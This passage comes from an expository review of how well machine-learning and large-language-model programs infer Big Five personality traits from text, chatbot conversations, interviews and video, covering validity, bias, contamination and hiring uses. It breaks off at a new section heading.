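Researchers can also look at the evidence a program relies on. Lynn and colleagues (2020), whose study is also in Novikov's review, asked two personality researchers to pick out passages that revealed a lot about the writer, then compared their choices with a trained model's. The two sets of choices agreed for openness and agreeableness, but agreement was no better than chance for conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. The model may have used clues that the experts missed, but it may also have relied on signs of something other than the trait.

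### Computers and friends as judges

Vendors could cite a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell as proof that software judges personality better than people do. The researchers used a program to predict participants' questionnaire scores from their Facebook likes, and compared it with Facebook friends who had rated the participants on ten items. According to Bleidorn and Hopwood, once the program had more than 100 likes, it agreed with self-reports better than the average friend did (a correlation of 0.49 for friends). Most of its advantage came from openness. The program's scores also predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and they predicted the size of people's online networks and their activity on them better than self-reports did.

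Bleidorn and Hopwood point out that the comparison with friends gave the program an advantage, because Youyou and colleagues had trained it, but not the friends, to reproduce self-reports. A friend who correctly rated someone as less considerate than she rated herself would have been marked as less accurate.

The study also reports that computer judgements agreed with one another (0.62) more than friends' judgements did (0.38). But the two computer judges were models each built on a different half of the same people's likes, so their agreement resembles split-half reliability, whereas two friends bring separate experiences and opinions.

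Another weakness in the results for outcomes is that likes can reveal an outcome directly. Someone who likes a politician's page has disclosed a political attitude, and someone who likes hundreds of pages is active on Facebook. A score built from those likes can predict political attitudes and Facebook activity without measuring personality. Bleidorn and Hopwood warn that such programs may be measuring interests or motives related to a trait, and that nobody has established what the scores measure.

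In a later study, Youyou and colleagues compared romantic couples and found that partners' program-generated scores were more alike (correlations of 0.20 to 0.47) than their questionnaire scores (below 0.15). They argued that couples really do have similar personalities, but that self-reports hide this because each partner uses the other as a standard of comparison. This is possible, since the reference-group effect would work that way. But couples also tend to be close in age, live in the same place, and like the same bands and restaurants, so a program that partly measures tastes would give them similar scores even if their personalities had nothing in common.

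Park and colleagues also compared their program's scores with friends' ratings for 745 users. The program's scores correlated at 0.39 with the users' self-reports, and a friend's rating correlated with them at 0.32, although the friends had answered only two items per trait. Averaging the program's score with the friend's rating raised the correlation to 0.45, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

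These figures also allow a rough test of whether the program's scores capture anything beyond people's descriptions of themselves. The scores correlated with friends' ratings at 0.24 on average. If they reflected only what the self-reports contain, the expected correlation would be 0.39 × 0.32, or about 0.12. Holding the self-reports constant leaves a correlation of about 0.13 between the program's scores and the friends' ratings, which is small but probably not due to chance. However, the friends could read the same posts that the program analyzed, so both may reflect how the person behaves on Facebook.

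### What outcomes the scores predict

To test criterion validity, developers need to correlate the program's scores with recorded outcomes, preferably alongside questionnaire scores for the same people. Park and colleagues did this for five traits and 14 measures, including life satisfaction, impulsiveness, number of Facebook friends and visits to the doctor. The program's correlation had the same sign as the questionnaire's in 60 of the 70 comparisons, and most of the exceptions were close to zero.

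The strength of the links differed more. Self-reported extraversion correlated at 0.24 with life satisfaction, while the program's extraversion score correlated at 0.13. For openness and liberal political views, the figures were 0.32 and 0.22. The questionnaire had a clear advantage in 21 of the 70 comparisons, perhaps partly because participants also reported most of the outcomes themselves, as in Soto's surveys. The program did slightly better on the number of Facebook friends (0.23 against 0.18), an outcome that came from the same platform as its text.

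One of the largest disagreements concerned conscientiousness and recent visits to the doctor. People who described themselves as conscientious reported slightly fewer visits (-0.05), while those the program scored as conscientious reported more (0.12). A health researcher who used the program's scores instead of self-descriptions would therefore have drawn the opposite conclusion about how conscientiousness relates to doctor visits.

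Fan's team had outcomes from outside the questionnaire, including university grades and ratings by other students. Master HR reports that the chatbot scores predicted performance weakly, but about as well as the self-reports did. In some analyses, adding the chatbot scores to the self-reports improved the predictions. This improvement is more useful evidence than agreement with a label, because it suggests the conversations contained some relevant information that the questionnaire missed.

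### Why agreement with a label does not carry over

In the earlier example of a vendor without an outcome study, the program correlated at 0.4 with a questionnaire and the questionnaire at 0.2 with job performance. Multiplying the two gave 0.08, on the assumption that the program was related to performance only through the questionnaire. Without that assumption, the range of possible values is enormous. To see why, put all three measures on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. Both the program's score and the outcome then consist of a part that follows the questionnaire and a remainder that has no correlation with it:

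- The program's score is 0.4 times the questionnaire score plus a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or 0.917.
- The outcome is 0.2 times the questionnaire score plus a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²), or 0.980.

The correlation between program and outcome is the sum of what they share through the questionnaire and what they share through the remainders:

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.917 × 0.980 × c = 0.08 + 0.90c

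Here c is the correlation between the two remainders. The two published correlations don't constrain c, which can be anything from -1 to 1, so the program's correlation with the outcome can lie anywhere from -0.82 to 0.98.

The correlation is 0.08 if c is 0. Extreme values of c are unlikely, because almost everything in the program's errors would have to relate to the outcome. But even small values matter. If c is 0.1, the correlation rises to 0.17, and if c is -0.1, it falls to about -0.01.

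Even two measures that correlate at 0.95 can differ by 0.29 in their correlation with an outcome, as Novikov and colleagues note, citing Carlson and Herdman. Only a study that measures the outcome itself can show how well a machine's scores predict it. Such a study has to be large, because researchers need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08.

### Predictions that come from age, gender or class

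Even when a score predicts an outcome, personality may not be the reason. Programs can infer age and gender from text much more accurately than the Big Five, as Gjurković found on Reddit. If a program's conscientiousness score correlates at 0.5 with age, and age correlates at 0.3 with income, the score will correlate at 0.15 with income even if nothing else in it is related to income. An employer could predict income more accurately from dates of birth, though doing so would be illegal in many places.

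The same can happen with social class. A program may associate certain spellings, place names or hobbies with careful people because wealthier users in the training data rated themselves as more careful. Its output would then predict salary or exam results partly because it reflects who grew up with money. Age or gender might also explain the odd result for doctor visits in Park's study, since older people and women tend to go more often. This explanation would need testing.

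Researchers can check whether a score's predictions depend only on demographics by comparing people of the same age, gender and background, or by holding these characteristics constant statistically. If the prediction disappears, the score added nothing beyond those characteristics. This check can be too strict, because people tend to become more conscientious as they age, and holding age constant also removes that real difference. It is therefore best to apply the same adjustment to the questionnaire. If the questionnaire still predicts the outcome and the program doesn't, the program was probably relying on demographic clues.

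### Measurement bias between groups

A program can also measure some groups differently from others. Tay, Woo and colleagues' *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)* defines measurement bias as a trained program giving different scores to people from different groups with the same ground-truth level of the trait, or being more accurate for one group than for another.

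By this definition, a difference in average scores is not enough to show bias. Women score higher than men on agreeableness in self-reports, so an unbiased program should find a difference too. A program can also be biased when the averages are equal. Suppose it exaggerates differences among women, so that an agreeable woman scores higher than an equally agreeable man and a disagreeable woman scores lower than an equally disagreeable man. The errors cancel out in the averages, but individual women still get the wrong scores.

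Bias can arise even when a program has learned something true. If it detects that a writer is a woman and raises her agreeableness score because women are more agreeable on average, she will get a higher score than a man who gave the same answers to the questionnaire.

Tay and colleagues describe several ways to test for such bias:

- Compare people from different groups who have the same questionnaire score. Developers need to do this at several points on the scale, with enough people at each point.
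- Compare whole groups, either after matching them on questionnaire scores or by checking whether the program enlarges or shrinks the gap that the questionnaire found. This can miss errors that cancel out.
- Compare the program's accuracy in each group. A group whose members differ little from one another will tend to show a lower correlation even if the program treats everyone alike.
- Fit a line relating the program's scores to the questionnaire scores, and see whether each group needs its own line. Small or unequal groups can distort the result.

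Samples from minority groups are often too small to compare reliably with the majority. If a developer finds a correlation of 0.4 among 50 members of a minority, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.61. Finding the same correlation in the majority would therefore be weak evidence that the program works equally well for both.

Bias may come from people's behaviour, the software or the labels. Groups may express the same trait in different words, and speech recognition may transcribe some accents less accurately, so the program receives garbled text. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the researchers behind the chatbot study wanted more work on whether its scores were fair to minority groups and whether people could fake them.

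All four tests assume the labels are correct, so they cannot reveal bias in the labels. The workers who labelled First Impressions favoured Caucasian speakers over African-American ones on every question. A program that reproduced their labels perfectly would pass all four tests and repeat the same bias. Researchers would need other evidence about the same speakers to detect it, such as ratings by people who know them well.

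## Language models that score personality from text

A developer no longer needs labelled examples to build a program that scores personality. In zero-shot scoring, the developer gives a large language model someone's text and asks for a score on each trait, without including any examples of people whose scores are already known. The model relies on its general training on huge amounts of text, including textbooks, questionnaires and descriptions of people.

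The prompt given to the model can be very short. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate Facebook posts from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five and return only the numbers. Other prompts give more guidance. The one in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (2025) describes the model as an expert psychologist and lists narrower parts of each trait, such as order and self-discipline for conscientiousness.

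A zero-shot model isn't fitted to a particular sample, so it can't overfit that sample, but it also has no information about how people in the sample tend to answer the questionnaire. Researchers have found correlations between zero-shot scores and self-reports ranging from below zero to above 0.6.

### Facebook posts and conversations with a chatbot

Peters and Matz used 1,000 adults from myPersonality who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and posted at least 200 status updates. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's latest 200 updates in batches of 20 and averaged the scores. Across the five traits, the correlation with self-reports averaged 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. Both are somewhat lower than the correlations Park's trained models achieved on Facebook posts, but those models needed tens of thousands of labelled users for training. Much of the accuracy came from the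 first 20 updates, or about 340 words.

The scores exaggerated the difference between men and women in agreeableness and missed the difference in neuroticism. Women rated themselves about 0.15 standard deviations more agreeable than men did (converted from the published test statistics), while GPT-4 scored women about 0.9 standard deviations higher. Women also rated themselves as clearly more neurotic, but neither model's neuroticism scores differed significantly between men and women. This is measurement bias of the kind Tay and colleagues describe. It does not explain the correlations, which stayed about the same when Peters and Matz removed the average difference between men's and women's scores.

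A chatbot can also ask questions, and its questions affect how much a person reveals. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*. They randomly assigned 566 Americans to one of six combinations of instructions, and each person sent 15 messages to a bot running on GPT-4. Afterwards GPT-4 scored every transcript with the same prompt, and participants completed a 60-item questionnaire. The table gives the average correlation between GPT-4's scores and the questionnaire scores.

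| Instruction to the bot | Users told to have a natural conversation | Users told to use the bot as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Get to know the user and rate the Big Five, without revealing this | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Get to know the user | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The results depended heavily on the instruction to the bot and little on the instruction to users. Because assignment was random and the scoring prompt stayed the same, the bot's side of the conversation must have caused most of the gap. Participants did not know what the study was about, and those whose bot was secretly assessing them found the conversation about as natural and pleasant as those whose bot was only getting to know them. GPT-4 could infer little about personality from ordinary requests for help. With the assistant bot, the correlation for conscientiousness was about zero in one group and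 0.06 in the other.

### Interviews about stressful events

The weakest results come from research interviews. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 518 of 555 interviews from studies of how people adjust to stress, keeping only those whose speakers had fully completed the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire. The speakers included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, recently injured people and first-year students. They talked about the previous day and about experiences such as a frightening event at work, and the transcripts averaged almost 3,000 words.

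GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, a Llama model from Meta and a DeepSeek model scored the transcripts. Their correlations ran from -0.18 to 0.27 for single questionnaire items. The highest for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. All four models had negative correlations on the item "is outgoing, sociable", which might seem among the easiest to judge from someone's account of their week.

Zhu and colleagues also sorted the trait scores into low, moderate and high. The best model put 49% of people in the right category for openness, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, never exceeded 0.11. Llama's predictions were at most one category off 100% of the time on three traits. With only three categories, a model can achieve this by rating everyone moderate, and Llama's scores had moved towards the middle.

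One model gave a participant an extraversion score of 4.5 out of 5 from an account of a busy week of recruitment events and outings with friends. The participant's self-reported score was 2.0. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model mistook a temporary situation for a lasting tendency. A single interview about unusual events may make this mistake more likely.

The researchers also removed punctuation and "stop words", very common words that older text-analysis programs usually ignore. This may have hurt the results, though the missing words were probably not the main problem. The standard list they used includes "I" and "not", so "I am not shy" becomes "shy". Their follow-up, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, kept the transcripts in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions, and GPT-5 mini's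 best zero-shot correlation was still only 0.16.

### Repeating a run on the same text

GPT-4.1 mini gave almost the same scores when Zhu and colleagues ran it three times on 50 transcripts, shuffling the order of the segments. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when every run gives each person an identical score, was 0.81 for agreeableness, 0.97 for extraversion and 1.00 for conscientiousness.

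*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, calls the agreement between a model's repeated scores for the same transcript "test–retest reliability". The journal version calls it "inference stability", which is more accurate. When a person answers a questionnaire twice, the second set of answers reflects a different day, a different mood and perhaps a different reading of the questions. When a model scores the same transcript twice, the person contributes nothing new, so the comparison measures only the randomness in the model's output. Developers can reduce that randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which Zhu and colleagues had set close to its minimum.

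A program that scored extraversion by counting the letter "e" would get a perfect reliability of 1.00 if it scored the same text twice. A vendor who advertises high reliability should therefore say whether the second score came from new material.

Models can agree with one another and still be inaccurate. On whole traits, three of the models agreed with one another at 0.54 to 0.76, far better than any of them agreed with the participants, probably because they had learned similar associations from similar training text, including any stereotypes in it. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step before scoring, agreement between models fell to between 0.11 and 0.34, and accuracy did not improve consistently.

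Asking a model to rate its confidence doesn't seem to help. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, tried this on public collections of essays and tweets. According to a summary by Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, the ratings were unreliable, and asking for them made the personality scores worse. The best correlations in that study were between 0.25 and 0.29.

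### Diaries and streams of thought

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026, reported much more favourable results. The study included more than 160 people in two groups. One group recorded whatever was on their minds, and the other made short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, read the transcripts and answered personality questions as they judged each speaker would.

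Wright and colleagues report that the scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who know the speaker usually do. In Connelly and Ones's averages, a friend's ratings correlate with self-reports at about 0.3 to 0.4, and a relative's at about 0.4 to 0.5. The scores also predicted daily emotions, stress, social behaviour, and whether people had received a psychiatric diagnosis or sought treatment.

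The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* says that the models can judge people as accurately as those closest to them, or better. It later says that the study did not compare the models with friends' or relatives' judgements. The study instead used typical figures from earlier research on other people. Participants may also have mentioned some of the predicted outcomes in the recordings. For example, if someone mentions her therapist, a model can use that to predict that she is in treatment without inferring a personality trait.

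In a second paper on the diary group, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) used the diaries of 108 people to score psychological problems, such as negative emotions and impulsiveness, instead of ordinary traits. Each day, participants spent about a minute describing the day's most significant event, including how they had behaved and felt. They made an average of 15 recordings of about 120 words each. The researchers averaged the scores from six large language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

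These scores correlated at 0.42 on average with what participants reported about themselves over the same days. Their average correlation with a questionnaire from the start of the study was 0.28, close to the results for Facebook posts. The higher figure may partly reflect what happened on those days, since a bad fortnight affects both the diaries and the daily self-reports. The sample of 108 is also small, so a correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.56.

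The paper's best evidence comes from interviews rather than self-report questionnaires. Trainee clinical psychologists interviewed the participants before the diaries began, and the models' scores for negative emotions correlated at 0.54 with the interviewers' ratings of the same tendency and at 0.60 with symptoms of depression and anxiety disorders. The correlations with interview ratings of antagonism and excessive self-control were below 0.15, though the participants' own daily reports did no better. The researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers of people with and without a history of mental health treatment. Such a sample varies more in distress than the general public, which tends to raise correlations.

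### Training the model on labelled examples

A developer who has labelled examples can use them to fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training so that its weights adjust to the task. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of scoring open-ended written answers. Every method had some validity, but agreement with self-reports was lowest for zero-shot scores and highest for fine-tuned ones. When models were trained to predict people's ratings of the answers, the average correlation was 0.83. As with video clips, a program can agree much more closely with people who judged the same material than with a self-report.

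In a follow-up, Zhu and colleagues found a far larger gain from fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on about 414 of the 518 interviews and testing it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation was 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, compared with 0.16 and 0.07 for GPT-5 mini on the same interviews without fine-tuning. But the correlation for openness stayed slightly below zero, and the one for extraversion was 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other, although both runs used the same settings.

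A correlation of 0.72 needs a careful check because it is well above the 0.42 to 0.48 that Novikov and colleagues considered the credible limit. The interviews came from five studies with different kinds of people and different questions. A model can easily tell a firefighter from a student, so if the groups' average scores differ, it can do well by predicting each group's average. Predicting only these averages gives a correlation equal to the square root of the share of variance that lies between groups. If a quarter of the variance in conscientiousness lay between groups, that correlation would be 0.50.

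Two other results make this worth checking. A simpler method, which turned each transcript into a list of numbers and fitted a formula to them, worked as well with 82 training interviews as with 414 (average correlations of 0.31 and 0.27). A method can learn to recognise five groups from few examples, but it usually needs many to learn subtle signs of personality. The researchers suggest another explanation, that they had not tuned the formula. The sample's average self-ratings were also below the middle of the scale for conscientiousness and agreeableness (2.74 and 2.63 out of 5), the two traits on which fine-tuning worked best. Most people rate themselves above the middle on both.

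Real differences between the groups or differences in how the original studies coded their answers could produce this pattern. If the coding differed, the labels would be partly wrong, and the poor zero-shot results on these interviews would understate what the models can do. Calculating the correlation within each group would show how much of the 0.72 remains.

### What could explain the gap between studies

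The zero-shot studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them is clean.

| Study | Text | Self-report label | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook updates, about 3,400 words | 100 items | GPT-4 | 0.31 on average |
| Peters and colleagues | 15 messages to a bot that assesses personality | 60 items | GPT-4 | 0.44 on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | One interview, about 3,000 words | 10 items | Four models, separately | 0.25 at best |
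| *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* | 20 short guided chats | 50 items | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | About 15 diaries, 1,800 words in all | 81 items daily, on psychological problems | Average of six models | 0.42 on average |

**The questions people answer** are the best-supported explanation, because Peters and colleagues tested their effect by random assignment. Chawota and colleagues found the same with written answers. Prompts aimed at a particular trait worked better than general ones because people included more information relevant to that trait.

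Li's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance on the Validity of Linguistic-Based Psychological Trait Scores*, provides contrary evidence from transcripts of 133 people talking to a chatbot about their vocational interests. According to its abstract, personality scores from these transcripts agreed with self-reports about as well as scores from questions designed to assess personality, and sometimes better. The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if validity depends on whether a question gets people to talk about themselves. For example, people reveal something about their extraversion when they say they would hate to work alone, but not when they ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

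**People describing their own traits.** The more a conversation resembles a questionnaire, the less a model has to infer. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, one of the 20 opening questions was whether the participant would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A person who answers "alone, I'm an introvert" has practically filled in the questionnaire item. A test based on such answers would still be usable, but it would be a self-report in another format, with the same self-flattery and blind spots. To measure how much these self-descriptions affect the scores, researchers could delete every sentence in which people describe their own character and score the remaining text again. None of the studies in the table reports doing this.

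Zhu and colleagues tested whether the length of the text matters by cutting their transcripts short. With the first 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words, they rose to about 0.2 for the best-predicted traits, and they were no higher with the full transcripts. Lack of text therefore can't explain the poor results for interviews, which were longer on average than two weeks of diaries.

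**Averaging over models.** Wright and colleagues found that the average of their seven models agreed with self-reports better than single models did. The likely gain is easy to estimate. If each of k models correlates at r with the self-report and the models correlate at m with one another, the average correlates with the self-report at:

r × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × m))

With Zhu's best result of 0.25, seven models and an m of 0.65, this gives 0.30. An unlimited number of such models would reach only 0.31, because averaging cannot remove the errors they share.

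**The model.** On the same Facebook posts, GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the difference was not statistically significant for any trait. GPT-5 mini is newer than GPT-4 but did much worse on interviews than GPT-4 did on posts or chats, so the text probably matters more than the model's age. However, Zhu and colleagues used mostly small models, while Wright's and Ringwald's teams used larger ones. Running the larger models on Zhu's interviews would show how much model size matters. More capable models have since replaced all of these and may do better.

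A ten-item questionnaire such as the BFI-10 contains more random error than one with 60 or 100 items, but correcting Zhu's correlation of 0.25 for the BFI-10's usual retest reliability of 0.75 raises it only to 0.29. A direct test would give the same people both a short and a long questionnaire, which the studies did not do.

A two-week diary averages out good and bad days, as Epstein's argument about single acts would predict. When Ringwald and colleagues split the diary material into halves, the models' scores for the two halves agreed at about 0.70. But guided chats held in a single sitting gave correlations as high as the diaries did, so one occasion can be enough if the questions are direct enough.

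*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* had the highest range of correlations in the table but only 33 participants. Its correlation of 0.58 for extraversion is compatible with a true value from about 0.30 to 0.77, and its 0.38 for agreeableness with one from 0.04 to 0.64. Its claim that chat and questionnaire gave "statistically equivalent" scores for three traits is mistaken. The average scores did not differ significantly, but a study this small can easily miss a sizeable difference. Participants rated the two sets of scores as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, even for extraversion and agreeableness, where the averages did differ significantly. A client's feeling that a profile fits is therefore weak evidence that the profile is right.

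### Scores that lean towards yes

Language models can also score everybody too high or too low. In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Czech speakers to write four short letters: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. GPT-3.5 scored each letter on one trait at a time. Derner and colleagues found a "positivity bias" on every trait when they compared these scores with the writers' self-reports. Di Cursi and colleagues describe the pattern as many "high" scores and few "low" ones.

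Zhu and colleagues found a similar bias. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the models put up to nearly 300 more of the 518 people in the high category than the self-reports did, though part of that gap may come from unusually low self-report labels. A client learns little from being rated highly agreeable if the program gives most people the same rating.

The direction of the bias varies between studies. On Facebook posts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than they described themselves. In the chatbot experiment, GPT-4's scores were too low on all five traits, by about 0.4 points out of 5 for openness and 1.5 for neuroticism. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount found in another study. To put the program's scores on the right scale, the developer needs questionnaire scores from a few hundred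 people in the setting where the program will operate. This adjustment makes the scores less misleading for individuals but does not improve how well the program ranks people.

The bias does more damage when the model must answer yes or no. Di Cursi and colleagues asked GPT-4 and four small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) whether each trait was present in texts from Essays, myPersonality and PANDORA. Accuracy often hid uneven recall, meaning a model found most of the people with one label and few of those with the other.

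This can happen even when the two labels are equally common. If a model labels 450 of 500 extraverts and 400 of 500 other people as extraverts, it has recognised only 20% of the people who are not extraverts. Its overall accuracy is still 55%, which can look like a small but general improvement on guessing.

Di Cursi and colleagues tested 135 combinations of model, dataset, trait and prompt. Only 13 had an F1 of at least 0.5 for both labels, although tossing a coin would score about 0.5 for both when the labels are equally common. The most balanced result was for agreeableness on the myPersonality dataset, where Mistral, a small model, scored about 0.6 for both.

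A longer prompt that described each trait made the models follow the required format more reliably, but it also made them answer yes more often. This may be because the prompt's template lists behaviours that should lead to a yes, but only adjectives for a no. The test was also hard because the PANDORA texts had a median length of 25 words, which is rarely enough to show how conscientious the writer is.

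### Whether the models had already seen the data

Language models learn from internet text, and some personality datasets are online. Anyone can download the Essays collection with both the students' writing and their labels. PANDORA's comments came from Reddit, where many users also displayed their personality type. If a model was trained on this material, it could in principle reproduce a person's label instead of inferring it, a problem known as contamination. Splitting the data into training and test sets does not prevent this, because the developer of the personality program has no control over the language model's earlier training.

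The chatbot experiment largely avoids this problem because Peters and colleagues collected the conversations in February 2024 and scored them with a version of GPT-4 dated June 2023, which could not have trained on them. The 0.44 for directed chats is therefore better evidence of real inference than the same figure on Essays would be. Zhu's interviews are not publicly available, so a model is also unlikely to have trained on them.

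The results on public datasets give little sign that models have memorised the labels. A model that had memorised them would get nearly everyone right, but Di Cursi's models were often close to guessing on the Essays dataset, and Piastra and Catellani's correlations stayed below 0.30. Partial contamination is harder to rule out, and a result from one model cannot be assumed to hold for the next, which may have trained on more of the internet. Researchers can check by giving a model the first half of an essay and seeing whether it reproduces the rest word for word. This detects memorised text but can miss text that the model learned less exactly, so new, unpublished essays are a safer test.

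## Personality scores in hiring

In an automated video interview, an applicant answers set questions alone in front of a camera, and software scores the recording. HireVue, one of the larger vendors, reported in 2022 that it had hosted more than 26 million video interviews and 5 million AI-based assessments, according to Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues in *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* Employers like the method because it is cheap and because applicants can easily fake a questionnaire. Whether the personality scores are better than a questionnaire's depends largely on the label the developers trained the software to predict.

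### The same interviews with two kinds of label

In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) compared software trained on self-reports with software trained on interviewers' ratings. They used mock interviews with 1,073 people in three samples. In the first, 324 online workers told a personal story or talked about a dream job and a setback. In the other two samples, 432 students answered general questions about themselves, leadership and teamwork, and 317 students answered five questions written to bring out the Big Five traits.

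The "interviewers" were doctoral students or undergraduate assistants who had an hour or two of training, then watched the recordings without ever meeting the candidates. At least three of them rated each candidate on a ten-item questionnaire. Most candidates also rated themselves, on 50 or 60 items.

The researchers fitted a separate model for each trait, sample and kind of label, 30 in all. They used elastic net regression, which gives a weight to each measured feature of people's words, voice and facial movements, and shrinks the less useful weights, many of them to zero. They tested each model on people from the same sample whose data had not been used to fit it, then on the other samples, whose members had answered different questions. The table shows the average correlation between the models' scores and the kind of label they were trained on.

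| Trait | Self-report, same sample | Self-report, new sample | Interviewers, same sample | Interviewers, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Agreeableness | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Emotional stability | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Openness | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The models trained on self-reports were close to useless on new interviews, but those trained on interviewers' ratings lost little accuracy when the questions changed. This matters because some vendors let each client write its own questions.

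Hickman and colleagues wanted the software to match a single human rater, and judged that it did for some traits. Their benchmark was the correlation between two individual raters, which averaged 0.46 in the first sample. But they compared the software with the average of several raters, which is less noisy and so easier to agree with. If two raters correlate at 0.46, one rater should correlate at about 0.57 with the average of three others. The software's correlations averaged 0.41 in that sample. By this stricter comparison, only its extraversion score was as good as a person's.

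To measure retest reliability, the researchers had 99 more students do the same interview twice, usually about two weeks apart. For the models trained on interviewers' ratings, the two scores correlated at 0.70 for extraversion, 0.65 for conscientiousness, 0.52 for openness, 0.43 for agreeableness and 0.23 for emotional stability. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer shortlists the top fifth of applicants on conscientiousness, only about half of them would make the shortlist again two weeks later. For emotional stability, about 30% would, compared with 20% if the employer chose at random.

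A harder test is to score the first interview with one model and the second with a model trained on a different sample. The correlation between the two scores was still 0.66 for extraversion and 0.53 for conscientiousness. For emotional stability it was 0.05, so a candidate's score on that trait depended almost entirely on which model the employer used.

The self-report models for emotional stability had the opposite problem. Their scores were fairly stable (0.76) but hardly agreed with how people in new samples described themselves (0.10). The models were evidently measuring some lasting trait other than emotional stability. This may have been gender, since the models used pitch and women tend to rate themselves as more anxious, but the study did not test this.

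The five scores also overlapped. On new samples, scores from the first group's models correlated with one another at only 0.19 on average. Scores from the third group's models correlated at 0.39, slightly more than their agreement with the interviewers (0.36). Human interviewers can be worse at telling traits apart. In a 2005 study of structured personality interviews by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues, ratings of the same trait correlated at 0.32, while ratings of different traits by the same method correlated at about 0.43.

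### What the interviewers and the software have in common

As with strangers' impressions of short videos, the interviewers' ratings were easier to reproduce than self-reports, mainly because the interviewers and the software judged the same material. Fewer people had usable self-reports, which may also have contributed.

Agreement with the interviewers would be good evidence about traits if the interviewers had judged the traits well. Their ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.33 for extraversion but only 0.09 for conscientiousness, the trait employers most want. The software's conscientiousness scores correlated with the interviewers' ratings at 0.44. If those ratings are the scores' only link to self-reports, the expected correlation between the scores and self-reports is 0.44 × 0.09, or 0.04. Self-reports have their own errors, so this does not prove the interviewers wrong, and a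 third source is needed to determine which is more accurate.

Hickman and colleagues compared the software's scores with students' grades and test results, which the students reported themselves. The software's conscientiousness scores correlated with school grades at 0.09 to 0.21, depending on the sample and model, compared with 0.22 and 0.25 for self-reported conscientiousness. None of the software's trait scores had a statistically significant correlation with university grades. In one student sample, adding the software's scores to the self-reports and interviewers' ratings explained another 2% to 3% of the variation in school grades and 6% to 7% in a mathematics test. The gains in the other sample were not statistically significant.

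The conscientiousness scores also correlated at 0.10 to 0.19 with results on the verbal part of the SAT, a US university admissions test, while self-reported conscientiousness did not (-0.01 and 0.06). In every sample, candidates scored higher on conscientiousness if they spoke more words and used more long ones. The software may partly have been scoring how articulate people sounded, not only how diligent they were. It probably learned this from the interviewers, whose conscientiousness ratings correlated similarly with the verbal test (0.17 and 0.19).

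Using more words also raised the extraversion score in every sample, which helps explain why the traits overlapped. It may explain some of the success with new questions, since talkative people tend to talk at length whatever the question. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that raters' shared stereotypes could produce the same consistency.

Elena Auer reached a compatible conclusion in her dissertation, *Choosing a “Source of Truth”* (2022). Software that read interview transcripts predicted interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness much better than it predicted self-ratings. Its scores also took on the strengths and weaknesses of the ratings it was trained on, which Auer calls a proxy effect. They didn't match those ratings exactly, so a vendor can't simply quote the reliability or validity of the human ratings as the software's own.

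In a summary of Hickman's study, SIOP, the US-based professional society for workplace psychologists, advises employers to proceed cautiously. It notes that the study relied mostly on students and did not measure job performance or test for bias. It also repeats a recommendation to focus on visible traits "such as agreeableness and extraversion". The study's results support this for extraversion, but its results for agreeableness were among the weakest.

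### Applicants with a job at stake

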